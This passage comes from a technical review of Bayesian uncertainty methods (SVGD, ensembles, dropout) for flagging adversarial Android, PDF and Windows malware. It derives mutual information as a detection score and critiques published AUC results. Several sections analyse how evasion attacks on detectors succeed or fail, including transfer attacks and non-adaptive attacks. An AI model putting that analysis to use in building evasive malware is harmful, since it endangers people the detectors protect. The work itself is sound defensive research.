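Each SVGD particle follows a weighted sum of all the particles' loss gradients, with nearby particles counting more, whereas an ordinary ensemble member follows only its own gradient. This draws the particles towards network weights that fit the training data.

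**The repulsive term.** Working out the gradient of the kernel gives

∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) = k(θⱼ, θᵢ) (θᵢ − θⱼ) / h²,

which points from particle j towards particle i. The two minus signs in the update cancel, so particle i moves away from particle j. The push is strongest when the particles are a distance h apart and fades for distant ones. It is also zero for two identical particles, so SVGD still needs different starting weights.

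In the example with C and D, the particles can move apart by trading one weight against the other, because the loss depends only on the sum. The members of an ensemble keep whatever difference they started with, but SVGD increases the difference until the prior, if the loss includes one, stops it. This may be why SVGD separated adversarial Android malware from benign apps better than the other approximations did in Doan and colleagues' tests.

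Doan and colleagues set the kernel's bandwidth h to the median distance between particles and recompute it at every step. Two particles at the median distance then have a kernel value of e^(−1/2), or 0.61. Liu and Wang choose a narrower kernel, with a value of 1/n at the median distance for n particles, so that a particle's own gradient has about as much weight as all the others combined. For ten particles at equal distances from each other, a particle's own gradient makes up 53% of the total weight in Liu and Wang's version. It makes up only 15% with the formula that Doan and colleagues give, so their particles share much more of their movement.

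The factor γ sets how strongly the particles, each of which is a network, repel one another. Liu and Wang's derivation uses the gradient of the full log posterior and has no γ, which is equivalent to γ = 1. With any other value, the particles approximate the posterior raised to the power 1/γ. If γ is above 1, this distribution is flatter than the posterior, so the networks spread out more. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also gives 1 as the correct strength for a related method in the ideal case, but says users can tune it in practice. Doan and colleagues describe γ as a trade-off between diversity and a low loss, so a defender who tunes it is partly choosing how much the networks disagree.

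If γ is zero, nothing pushes the particles apart, and they can all settle at the same peak. This still differs slightly from an ordinary ensemble because the kernel mixes the particles' gradients. The mixing stops only if h also shrinks towards zero, and each particle then follows its own gradient to a nearby peak.

If n is 1, the only kernel value is k(θ, θ) = 1 and its gradient is zero, so the update becomes θ ← θ − τ∇ℓ(θ), which is ordinary gradient descent. Liu and Wang see this as an advantage over random sampling, because even a few particles should predict about as well as a normally trained network. They used 20 particles for their own Bayesian neural networks, which had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units.

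With ten weight samples, the four methods require:

| Method | Training | Stored numbers per weight | Passes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | One network with random weights | 2 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary network with dropout | 1 | 10 |
| Ensemble | Ten networks, separately | 10 | 10 |
| SVGD | Ten networks together, with 45 distances between them at each step | 10 | 10 |

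Calculating the distances takes little computation compared with the ten loss gradients. SVGD differs more from an ensemble in practice because it needs the current weights of all ten networks at every step, whereas a defender can train ensemble members one after another on a single machine.

### Different weights can give the same predictions

SVGD pushes the particles' weights apart, but the uncertainty score depends on their predictions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10^158 ways. Two particles could therefore have very different weights and still be the same detector, which D'Angelo and Fortuin describe as a false sense of diversity.

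They are also concerned that a shared gradient may not suit every network. Two networks at different peaks may use their weights in quite different ways, so a change that improves one need not improve the other. The kernel is supposed to give distant particles little influence, but distance is a poor guide to similarity between points with very many coordinates.

In their alternative, the repulsive ensemble, each member follows its own loss gradient with only a repulsive term added. This term can push apart the members' weights or their predictions (repulsion in function space). To push the predictions apart, they compare the members' outputs on a batch of training examples, compute a push that would make those outputs differ, and use each network's derivatives to convert that push into a weight change. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*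 (2024) lists further variants that separate the networks' internal features or their gradients with respect to the input.

D'Angelo and Fortuin compared these methods on a curve-fitting problem with two clusters of data points and a gap between them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed high uncertainty in the gap. Ordinary ensembles, SVGD and repulsion between weights did not, while the function-space methods, including a version of SVGD, came close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's result.

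The differences were smaller on real images. The researchers trained networks on one set of images and used disagreement to detect images from another. The AUCs were:

| Method | Clothing (FashionMNIST) against digits (MNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) against house numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 97.5% | 73.6% |
| SVGD on weights | 97.3% | 71.0% |
| SVGD in function space | 97.5% | 71.2% |
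| Repulsive ensembles on weights | 97.0–97.9% | 72.5–73.5% |
| Repulsive ensembles in function space | 97.8–98.0% | 75.2–75.8% |

SVGD on weights, the method that worked best for malware, did slightly worse here than an ordinary ensemble on both tasks. Function-space repulsion helped when the score was disagreement. But when the score was predictive entropy, the ordinary ensemble did best on the second task, with 84.3% against about 79% for function-space repulsion. Function-space repulsion compares the networks on training examples, which could be a limitation for malware because those examples by definition lack the unusual combinations of features that an attacker creates.

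Doan and colleagues offer some evidence that their SVGD particles differ in their predictions. They measured diversity on adversarial Android apps by the KL divergence between each network's output and the average output. SVGD had the highest diversity, followed by the ensemble, with dropout and variational inference lower. They take this as support for the idea that diverse networks capture uncertainty better. However, averaged over the networks, this divergence equals the mutual information, which is also their detection score. The measurement confirms that the SVGD networks disagree about attacked apps, but it isn't independent evidence for why detection works. Doan and colleagues call their approximation of the posterior "still coarse".

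### Ensembles of larger networks

Members of an ensemble tend to become more alike as the networks get larger. D'Angelo and Fortuin explain that a larger network is less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum, so its final predictions depend less on its starting weights. Researchers call the resulting loss of disagreement between members "epistemic collapse".

In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) measured this on image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights, using ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They left three classes of images out of training and tested whether uncertainty could detect them. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of the total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Detection still improved, so a smaller amount of disagreement can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. But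 the aleatoric part of the uncertainty often detected the unfamiliar images better than the epistemic part did, which weakens the case for a method that relies on disagreement.

Part of the collapse comes from using few networks. Christensen and colleagues show that some combinations of low aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty are impossible with a finite number of predictions. For n networks, the excluded region extends up to an aleatoric uncertainty of log(2)/n, which is 0.1 bits for n = 10. When all the networks are very confident, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part. Using few networks also underestimates disagreement on average. In their experiments, adding networks raised the epistemic share and improved detection, but required more computation.

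Kirsch proposed another explanation in 2025, that a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If so, much of the disagreement cancels out inside each network before anyone compares the networks' outputs.

Size is not the only cause of small epistemic uncertainty. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found even smaller epistemic uncertainty in standard networks for graph-structured data. The ensemble members converged to very similar predictions despite different starting weights, and they still agreed when the inputs shifted away from the training data and errors increased. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the epistemic part of a language model's loss into a component that an ensemble can access and one that it cannot. An error that all members share produces no disagreement, however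 many networks the ensemble has.

These experiments used images, graphs and text. The malware detectors are simple feed-forward networks, so increasing their size may cause a milder collapse. A defender who moves to a larger network to catch more ordinary malware would still need to check that the predictions from the ten weight samples differ as much on attacked files as they did before.

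## Mutual information as the detection score

To decide whether to flag a file, a defender has to turn the ten networks' predictions into one number. Doan and colleagues test two scores, predictive entropy and mutual information. Both start from the entropy of a malware probability p, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Changing the unit multiplies every file's score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

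### Derivation and estimate

Mutual information measures how much knowing the weights θ would reveal about the label y of a file x. It compares each network's prediction with the prediction averaged over the posterior:

I(y; θ) = E_θ Σ_y p(y | x, θ) log₂ [ p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, data) ].

The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts. The numerator's part gives minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the other part, the denominator is the same for every θ, so averaging over θ turns p(y | x, θ) into p(y | x, data) and leaves the entropy of the averaged prediction. The result is

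I(y; θ) = H[p(y | x, data)] − E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)].

The first term is the predictive entropy, which covers both kinds of uncertainty. The second is the expected entropy, the uncertainty that would remain on average if the right weights were known. The second term represents the aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between the two terms represents the epistemic uncertainty.

With n weight samples that give malware probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and an average of p̄, the Monte Carlo estimate is

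score = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ).

Nguyen and colleagues used the same estimate for Windows malware, with 16 predictions per file on the EMBER data and five on SOREL-20M. Some of their models were ensembles of separately trained classifiers, which are not samples from a posterior. The score can be computed the same way for an ensemble, but it measures only how much the members disagree. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* notes, mutual information requires the weights to be random.

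### The detector step by step

1. The detector extracts features from the file and puts them into a vector x.
2. Ten networks each compute a malware probability for x.
3. The detector averages the ten probabilities and labels the file malicious if the average is at least 0.5.
4. It computes the score from the same ten probabilities.
5. It flags the file if the score is above a threshold that the defender has chosen in advance.

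The label and the flag are separate outputs. The flag matters most for files with a benign label, because the detector would otherwise let them through. Here are four possible files, with an illustrative threshold of 0.3 bits:

| Ten malware probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | Malicious, not flagged |
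| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Malicious, not flagged |
| Seven 0.05, three 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.904 | 0.286 | 0.618 | Benign, flagged |
| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | Benign, not flagged |

If the file with split predictions is adversarial malware, the attack has changed its label, but the detector can still catch it by its score. If the file with ten predictions of 0.01 is malware, the detector misses it. The score can't distinguish this file from ordinary benign software, because the predictions agree confidently for both.

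The file with ten predictions of 0.5 could be either the backup tool or the spyware from the earlier example, whose feature vectors were identical. Predictive entropy ranks it as more suspicious than the file with split predictions, while mutual information gives it a score of zero.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the score also measures how much we would learn about the weights from a file's true label. If an analyst finds that the file with split predictions is malware, Bayes' rule raises the total probability of the three networks that gave it 0.95 from 30% to 89% (0.3 × 0.95 / 0.32). If the analyst finds that it is benign, their total falls to 2%. For the file with ten predictions of 0.5, either label leaves every network's probability unchanged.

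The earlier example with features C and D follows the same pattern. When only C was added to the app, the three detectors gave malware probabilities of 0.018, 0.269 and 0.881, so the score was 0.465 bits. When both features were added, all three detectors gave 0.018, so the score was zero.

### The score as an average divergence

The formula at the start of the derivation is an average of KL divergences. For a finite number of networks, this gives

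score = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄)). For the file with split predictions, the divergence from the average is 0.324 bits for each of the seven networks that gave 0.05 and 1.303 bits for each of the three that gave 0.95. The average is 0.7 × 0.324 + 0.3 × 1.303 = 0.618, the same as before. The three networks in the minority contribute 63% of the score.

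Because of this identity, the diversity measure of Doan and colleagues isn't independent evidence about SVGD's success. Averaged over the ten networks, it is the mean detection score on attacked files, here Android malware altered by the problem-space attack at ε = 90. It also leaves out benign files, so if the networks disagreed more about every file, diversity would rise but detection might not improve.

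A better test would vary the strength of SVGD's repulsion, keep everything else fixed, and measure diversity on files not used in the detection test. If the AUC rose and fell with that diversity, the explanation would have independent support.

### Entropy as a ceiling and variance as an approximation

Expected entropy can't be negative, so the score can't exceed the predictive entropy. An average prediction of 0.1 limits the score to 0.469 bits, and an average of 0.01 limits it to 0.081 bits. The score reaches this limit only if every network outputs exactly 0 or 1.

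Several earlier studies of adversarial images used a simpler score, the softmax variance, which is the variance of the networks' output probabilities. Smith and Gal explain why it works about as well as mutual information. The natural logarithm of p is roughly p − 1 when p is close to 1, so p log p is roughly p² − p. Substituting this into the formula for mutual information cancels the linear terms. Each label then contributes the average of its squared probabilities minus the square of their average, which is the variance. With two labels, the mutual information in nats is roughly twice the variance of the malware probability.

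For the file with split predictions, the variance is 0.170, which gives an approximate score of 0.340 nats or 0.49 bits. The exact score is 0.618 bits. The approximation works best when the average is near 0.5. Expanding around the average prediction instead gives

score ≈ Var(p) / (2 p̄ (1 − p̄)) nats,

so the same variance counts for more when the average is close to 0 or 1.

Variance and mutual information can rank two files in opposite orders. Suppose five networks give a borderline file a malware probability of 0.4 and the other five give it 0.6. Another file gets 0.001 from nine networks and 0.3 from the tenth. The borderline file has the higher variance, 0.0100 against 0.0080, but its mutual information is only 0.029 bits, against 0.100 for the other file. Mutual information is therefore better at detecting when a single network still gives some weight to malware after an attack has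 fooled the rest. But it also reacts more strongly when one network is slightly wrong about a benign file.

### Tests on images

To check whether mutual information separates unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending the pixels produces two overlapping digits that look unlike anything in the training data. Blending the compressed codes of an autoencoder produces a plausible digit that could belong to either class. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the pixel blends. The same pattern held across 3,000 random pairs.

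They then attacked their dropout classifier for photographs of cats and dogs and computed both scores from 20 passes per photograph. The fast gradient method changes the image in a single step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the momentum method also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. With a limit of 5 on the change to any pixel, the results were:

| Attack | Attacks that changed the dropout network's label | AUC, entropy without dropout | AUC, predictive entropy with dropout | AUC, mutual information with dropout |
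|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90.0% | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| Momentum iterative | 91.7% | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |
| Fast gradient | 56.3% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% |

Mutual information was the only score with an AUC above 50%. Doubling the limit to 10 made little difference. Smith and Gal think many ordinary photographs were ambiguous for the classifier and so had high entropy, while the attacks produced confident predictions.

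A detector that flags unusually low entropy would have had an AUC of about 93% against the basic iterative attack, compared with 73% for mutual information, but only 57% against the fast gradient method. An attacker could also evade this detector by stopping the attack as soon as the label changes.

Mutual information did little better than chance against the fast gradient method. Smith and Gal suspect this is related to the attack's low success rate. However, counting only the successful attacks lowered the AUC from 55.7% to 49.7%, so the failed attempts alone do not explain the poor result.

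The benign test images included photographs with random noise as well as clean ones, which probably made detection harder. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that random noise and attacks raised uncertainty in similar ways. They trained four kinds of Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and attacked the averaged prediction in a single step. Mutual information, predictive entropy and the variation ratio all rose. The variation ratio is the share of weight samples that do not predict the most common label.

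Predictive entropy rose under attack in that study, but the iterative attacks in the cats-and-dogs test lowered it. The number of steps may explain the difference, since an iterative attack can continue until the averaged prediction is wrong with high confidence. The better score therefore depends partly on how far the attacker goes. For SVGD detectors on Android malware, Doan and colleagues' AUCs for the two scores differ by at most 1.2 percentage points.

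### Does it measure epistemic uncertainty?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance. They say epistemic uncertainty should be highest when there is no information about the correct probability, which they represent by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and expected entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the predictions are 0 and half are 1, although this rules out every probability in between.

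This is only partly a problem for detecting attacks. Adversarial malware was expected to produce uncertainty because networks that fit the training data equally well would disagree about it, and the score measures that disagreement. The AUC also depends only on whether attacked files score higher than benign ones, so a score of 0.28 bits can be enough if benign files score close to zero.

The more serious case is an unfamiliar file for which every network gives a prediction near 0.5. Mutual information is then near zero, and only predictive entropy would reveal the problem. Young produced this effect with an ensemble of eight small networks. The training data contained no information about the answer to one question, and the true mutual information was 0.368 nats. During training, the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats because all the networks learned to make the same uncertain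 prediction.

Young's result assumes that training determines a single best prediction even for such questions, as it can for models trained on many simulated datasets. An ensemble such as a malware detector, trained once on one dataset, is closer to Young's other case, where disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights. Still, a defender can't assume unfamiliar files always produce disagreement.

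Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a set of predictions moves up or down without changing their spread. Predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 have a mutual information of 0.039 bits. Moving the range to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits, although a shift like this does not change the variance. (Their paper gives 0.08 for the second range, but direct integration gives 0.043.)

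Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand and the penalty for errors. The matching measure is variance if the penalty is squared error, and entropy if it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. On this view, two users who penalize errors differently can reasonably use different measures.

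Mutual information rises when predictions spread further apart around the same average, so a third objection from Wimmer and colleagues, that it can fall, is mistaken. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The predictive entropy depends only on the average prediction, so it stays the same. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions out lowers their average entropy, and the difference must rise. In their example, the average changes from 0.7 to 0.5, but mutual information still rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats their claim.

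Their experiments raise more practical doubts. When they reduced handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels, an ensemble of ten networks made many more errors, but its mutual information stayed very low. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on random polygons. The ensemble's mutual information rose, but so did its expected entropy. With the Laplace approximation, another way to approximate the posterior, almost all of the increase was in mutual information. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on the approximation, which is a reason to compare several, as Doan and colleagues do.

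Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that if epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, mutual information is only an estimate of it and can be very inaccurate. The expected entropy is computed from the current networks, so it may differ from the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. They suggest reading mutual information as the information that one more label would provide about the weights, as in the example of the analyst.

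Young proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would reduce, can contradict its usual measure, mutual information. As with features C and D, mutual information can count uncertainty as epistemic even when more data from the same source would never reduce it. One could instead call uncertainty epistemic if some kind of data would reduce it. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction but points out that one then has to specify which data.

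Researchers still use mutual information despite these criticisms. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split into expected entropy and mutual information as standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It also lists refinements for small ensembles and methods that train a model directly to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls the split principled and widely used.

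*An Isotropic Approach* uses variance instead, which has a similar decomposition:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Var(p).

For the file with split predictions, this is 0.2176 = 0.0475 + 0.1701, so disagreement accounts for 78% of the total when measured by variance, compared with 68% by mutual information.

Changing the formula may not help much with noisy data. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty performed almost at random when the data contained substantial aleatoric uncertainty. Malware datasets have some aleatoric uncertainty because antivirus labels are noisy and some different programs share a feature vector. A detector that works well on a dataset with clear labels may therefore do worse on one that includes files with doubtful labels.

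## Detection results on Android, PDF and Windows malware

Doan and colleagues tested predictive entropy and mutual information as scores for detecting adversarial malware among Android apps, PDFs and Windows programs. The main dataset contains about 152,000 Android apps from January 2017 to December 2018. Roughly 135,000 are benign and 15,000 malicious, where an app counts as malicious if at least four antivirus products flag it. The detectors use the DREBIN features.

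To get real adversarial apps, the researchers ran the problem-space attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. They downloaded more than 4,600 malicious apps from AndroZoo, a public archive of Android software, and altered them with budgets of 30, 60 and 90. They chose only apps that the base network had recognised as malware before the attack.

The researchers also ran projected gradient descent (PGD) directly on feature vectors, with the same budgets. An earlier paper from the same group, *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, confirms that a feature-space attacker has every option a problem-space attacker has. With a good enough search, PGD attacks should therefore be at least as hard to detect as problem-space attacks.

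The table gives the AUCs in per cent, with predictive entropy first and mutual information second. A single network has no value for mutual information, which measures disagreement between the predictions of several networks.

| Detector | Real apps, ε = 30 | Real apps, ε = 60 | Real apps, ε = 90 | PGD, ε = 30 | PGD, ε = 60 | PGD, ε = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.6 / – | 50.2 / – | 52.7 / – | 13.6 / – | 12.3 / – | 12.2 / – |
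| Dropout | 75.6 / 67.9 | 71.3 / 64.3 | 70.5 / 63.1 | 14.9 / 17.7 | 13.5 / 14.8 | 14.4 / 15.9 |
| Variational inference | 63.2 / 76.6 | 75.0 / 73.6 | 77.4 / 74.7 | 15.7 / 18.6 | 14.2 / 17.0 | 14.7 / 16.8 |
| Ensemble | 93.6 / 93.8 | 89.3 / 87.7 | 87.5 / 89.2 | 72.2 / 74.5 | 65.3 / 66.0 | 51.1 / 54.3 |
| SVGD | 98.0 / 98.5 | 96.9 / 97.3 | 96.8 / 97.3 | 97.0 / 97.6 | 97.2 / 97.7 | 97.3 / 97.9 |

On real apps, every Bayesian detector does better than chance, and the ensemble comes within about ten points of SVGD. The detectors' scores differ much more under PGD. Dropout and variational inference fall far below 50%, only a few points above the single network, so their weight samples usually disagree less about an attacked app than about a benign one. The ensemble drops to roughly chance at the largest attack budget, while SVGD's score hardly changes.

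The abstract describes Bayesian models as "generally capable" of identifying adversarial malware in both feature and problem space. The results on real apps support this description, but under PGD only one of the three Bayesian approximations works.

### A better posterior or a better score

The proposal combines a good approximation of the posterior with mutual information as the score, and the table shows how much each contributes. At ε = 90 on real apps, replacing dropout with SVGD raises the AUC for mutual information by 34 points, and replacing the ensemble with SVGD raises it by 8. Under PGD at the same budget, the gains are 82 and 44 points.

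Changing SVGD's score from entropy to mutual information adds between 0.4 and 0.6 points in all six tests. For dropout, the same change makes detection of real adversarial apps 7 to 8 points worse. For variational inference, it adds 13 points on real apps at ε = 30 but loses 3 at ε = 90.

So nearly all of SVGD's advantage comes from how the networks were trained, and a defender who kept plain entropy would lose very little. The choice of score mattered more for Smith and Gal's cat and dog photographs, many of which were probably ambiguous even without an attack. Perhaps few benign apps in this dataset are that ambiguous to the SVGD networks, which would make the two scores rank files in nearly the same order.

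Nguyen and colleagues say that useful uncertainty estimates do not necessarily need complicated Bayesian inference, and that ensembles average over models effectively. The results on real apps roughly fit this view, but the PGD results do not, unless something other than the posterior explains them.

### Attacks that change a few features

Doan and colleagues also tried two feature-space attacks with much smaller budgets, of 5, 10 and 15 changes. One is bit coordinate ascent (BCA), and the other is an attack that Grosse, Papernot and colleagues designed for malware. Both use the gradient to choose which features to switch on, a few at a time. These are the AUCs for mutual information, except for the single network, where the score is entropy:

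| Detector | BCA, ε = 5 | BCA, ε = 15 | Grosse attack, ε = 5 | Grosse attack, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.2 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Dropout | 90.3 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 91.7 |
| Variational inference | 85.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 97.7 |
| Ensemble | 97.3 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 99.1 |
| SVGD | 98.0 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 99.2 |

All the Bayesian detectors do well against these attacks, and an ordinary ensemble of ten separately trained networks is nearly as good as SVGD. For these attacks alone, there would be little reason to use a more complex method than the ensemble.

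The AUC rises with the attacker's budget in every row. But a larger budget can't make the best available attack easier to detect, because an attacker who may change fifteen features can still change only five. The rise means that these attacks, which aim only for a benign label, don't find the files that are hardest to detect from the uncertainty score.

A simple explanation for the rise is that a typical malicious app starts with a confident malware prediction, which has low entropy and leaves little room for disagreement. A few changes move the prediction part of the way towards 0.5, and more changes move it further, so the uncertainty increases. Some of the apps at ε = 5 may never have crossed the decision boundary. Doan and colleagues count every attacked app as a positive and do not report how many the detector labelled benign, so their AUCs can mix successful evasions with apps that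 the detector would have caught anyway.

A defender would want to know what share of attacked files get a benign label *and* no flag. The AUC doesn't give this number.

### PDFs and Windows programs

For PDFs, Doan and colleagues used the Contagio collection, with 16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious files. The attack is the "unbounded gradient attack" from earlier work on PDF classifiers, though they report it at budgets of 7 and 8. The AUCs for entropy and mutual information are:

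| Detector | ε = 7 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59.4 / – | 65.3 / – |
| Dropout | 61.1 / 60.5 | 66.2 / 67.5 |
| Variational inference | 64.5 / 75.1 | 69.5 / 76.0 |
| Ensemble | 71.5 / 73.7 | 74.8 / 76.2 |
| SVGD | 79.6 / 82.1 | 91.1 / 92.6 |

SVGD again performs best, but at ε = 7 it still scores a random benign PDF higher than a random attacked one about 18% of the time. On Android, this happened 3% of the time or less at every budget. Unlike on Android, variational inference is slightly ahead of the ensemble at the smaller budget.

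One extra unit of budget raises SVGD's AUC by more than ten points, while no other detector gains as much as eight. Doan and colleagues do not explain the jump. They give a single AUC for each setting, with no range over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump is due to chance. The Android results also lack a range, but a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

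For Windows, Doan and colleagues trained the detectors on EMBER and tested them on 1,001 working adversarial programs that Erdemir and colleagues had released in 2021. The programs were made with a greedy attack by Fleshman that had won a static evasion competition at the DEF CON hacker conference. Doan and colleagues present the results as ROC curves and describe them as consistent with the Android results. Since EMBER's features are quite unlike DREBIN's, this is some evidence that the approach isn't limited to yes-or-no feature vectors.

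### Which network the attacks targeted

The threat model assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge, but the files in each test may have been created by attacking a single network and then given to all five detectors. If so, the Bayesian detectors faced only a transfer attack.

The Windows programs are clearly a transfer attack. They existed before Doan and colleagues trained their detectors, so nobody could have optimised the programs against those detectors.

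It is less clear whether each detector faced Android apps designed to evade it. Doan and colleagues chose the original malware using one base network's classifications, and write that they generated "a set" of adversarial apps with the published code, which suggests that all five detectors faced the same apps. If so, at most one detector faced an attack designed for it. They do not say which network's gradient they used for PGD, BCA and the PDF attack.

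The entropy results give a clue about PGD. The attack made the single network confident that attacked apps were benign, which is why its AUC fell to 12%. With SVGD at ε = 90, however, the AUC for predictive entropy is 97.3%, so the averaged prediction for an attacked app is nearly always *less* confident than for a benign one. Whatever PGD did to the SVGD detector, it did not produce confident benign predictions. At least three things could explain this:

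- The SVGD networks may be so different that no vector within 90 changes fools them all. This is close to the view of Doan and colleagues, who hypothesise that the repulsive term keeps the networks diverse under strong attack.
- Such vectors may exist, but PGD failed to find them, for instance because the gradients of ten dissimilar networks point in conflicting directions.
- PGD may have followed the gradient of another network. The members of an ordinary ensemble train in the same way as the single network and would tend to share its weaknesses. SVGD particles train together under a different rule and might share fewer of them.

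Only the first would make SVGD a strong defence. The other two predict that a better attack would succeed.

A small anomaly in the first table is evidence against treating PGD as the worst case. For SVGD at ε = 60 and ε = 90, the AUC is slightly higher under PGD (97.7% and 97.9%) than under the problem-space attack (97.3% both times). The problem-space attack has fewer options, so a perfect feature-space search for low uncertainty would do at least as well with the same budget and malware. The difference is about half a point and could be noise, but it suggests that PGD missed better options.

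None of the attacks, as Doan and colleagues describe them, tries to keep the mutual information low, so none of them is adaptive.

### What the AUCs leave out

The tests leave out unaltered malware, which suits the practical purpose because flagging it by mistake does no harm, but they therefore test the hypothesis only partly. Benign apps outnumber malware nine to one in the Android training data, so the networks may disagree more about malicious apps in general. If so, part of the AUC would come from the file being malware rather than from the attack moving it into a region with little training data.

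An AUC for unaltered malware against benignware, in effect the result at ε = 0, would settle this. The nearest published figure is 98% for SVGD after five changes by BCA, and it would be useful to know how high it was before any changes.

The AUC is also a poor guide to performance at very low false positive rates, and Nguyen and colleagues write that malware detection often needs a rate of 0.01% or lower. At that rate, a detector with an AUC of 97.3% could catch anywhere from none of the attacks to nearly all of them. It would catch none if 2.7% of benign apps scored higher than every attacked app and the rest scored lower, because any threshold low enough to catch an attack would also flag that 2.7%. It would catch 97.3% of attacks with no false alarms if that share of attacked apps scored higher than every benign app and the rest scored lower than every benign app.

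The real curve lies between these two. Doan and colleagues plot it but do not report a detection rate at a low false positive rate.

### Li and colleagues' 24 detectors

Li and colleagues had reached their less favourable conclusion three years earlier. They built six versions of each of four Android detectors from earlier work: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling (which rescales the raw score to improve calibration), and versions using Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, an ensemble, and a weighted ensemble.

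The detectors were trained on the original DREBIN collection, with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. The attacks used a trained substitute network, a slightly smaller DeepDrebin with two layers of 160 units instead of 200. They altered the feature vectors of 1,112 malicious test apps to fool the substitute. Obfuscation techniques then turned the vectors into real apps, 1,100 for each of the two attacks.

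The stronger attack combines several versions of PGD with GDKDE, the gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues that rewards resemblance to benign files. The other is a mimicry attack, which alters malware to look like benign apps. The table shows the share of malicious apps that the detectors still labelled malicious, as a range over the six versions:

| Detector | Input | No attack | PGD with GDKDE | Mimicry |
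|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | DREBIN features | 96.0–96.6% | 0% | 64.6–69.9% |
| MultimodalNN | Manifest entries, strings, system calls and instruction frequencies | 96.8–97.8% | 0% | 84.3–89.6% |
| DeepDroid | Sequence of instructions | 87.3–95.0% | 84.0–93.6% | 82.0–92.8% |
| Droidetec | Sequence of function calls | 98.1–99.2% | 66.0–80.9% | 88.8–96.2% |

When transferred, the stronger attack fooled all twelve versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN on every app. The attacker did not need to know the detectors' weights, or even MultimodalNN's features.

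DeepDroid resisted the attack because it uses instruction sequences, which the substitute model did not use, so the attacker did not target them. Averaging over networks also helped somewhat where the attack transferred only partly. An ordinary Droidetec network detected 66% of the attacked apps, and an ensemble detected 81%. Li and colleagues conclude that using different kinds of features makes detectors more robust to transfer attacks, regardless of calibration method.

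### A loss at the numerical floor

Low accuracy alone doesn't show that uncertainty fails, because a detector could label every attacked app benign and still flag them all as uncertain. We would also need to know how confident the detector was in its wrong predictions, and the only evidence of that here is a single repeated number.

Li and colleagues report the average loss on attacked apps, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gives to the correct label, here "malicious". For both DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN, the loss under the stronger attack is 33.22 in every version except temperature scaling. It is the same for one network, for dropout, for variational inference and for both ensembles. Such different methods would hardly agree to two decimals by chance, and the number has a simple source:

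−log₂(10⁻¹⁰) = 10 × 3.3219 = 33.22.

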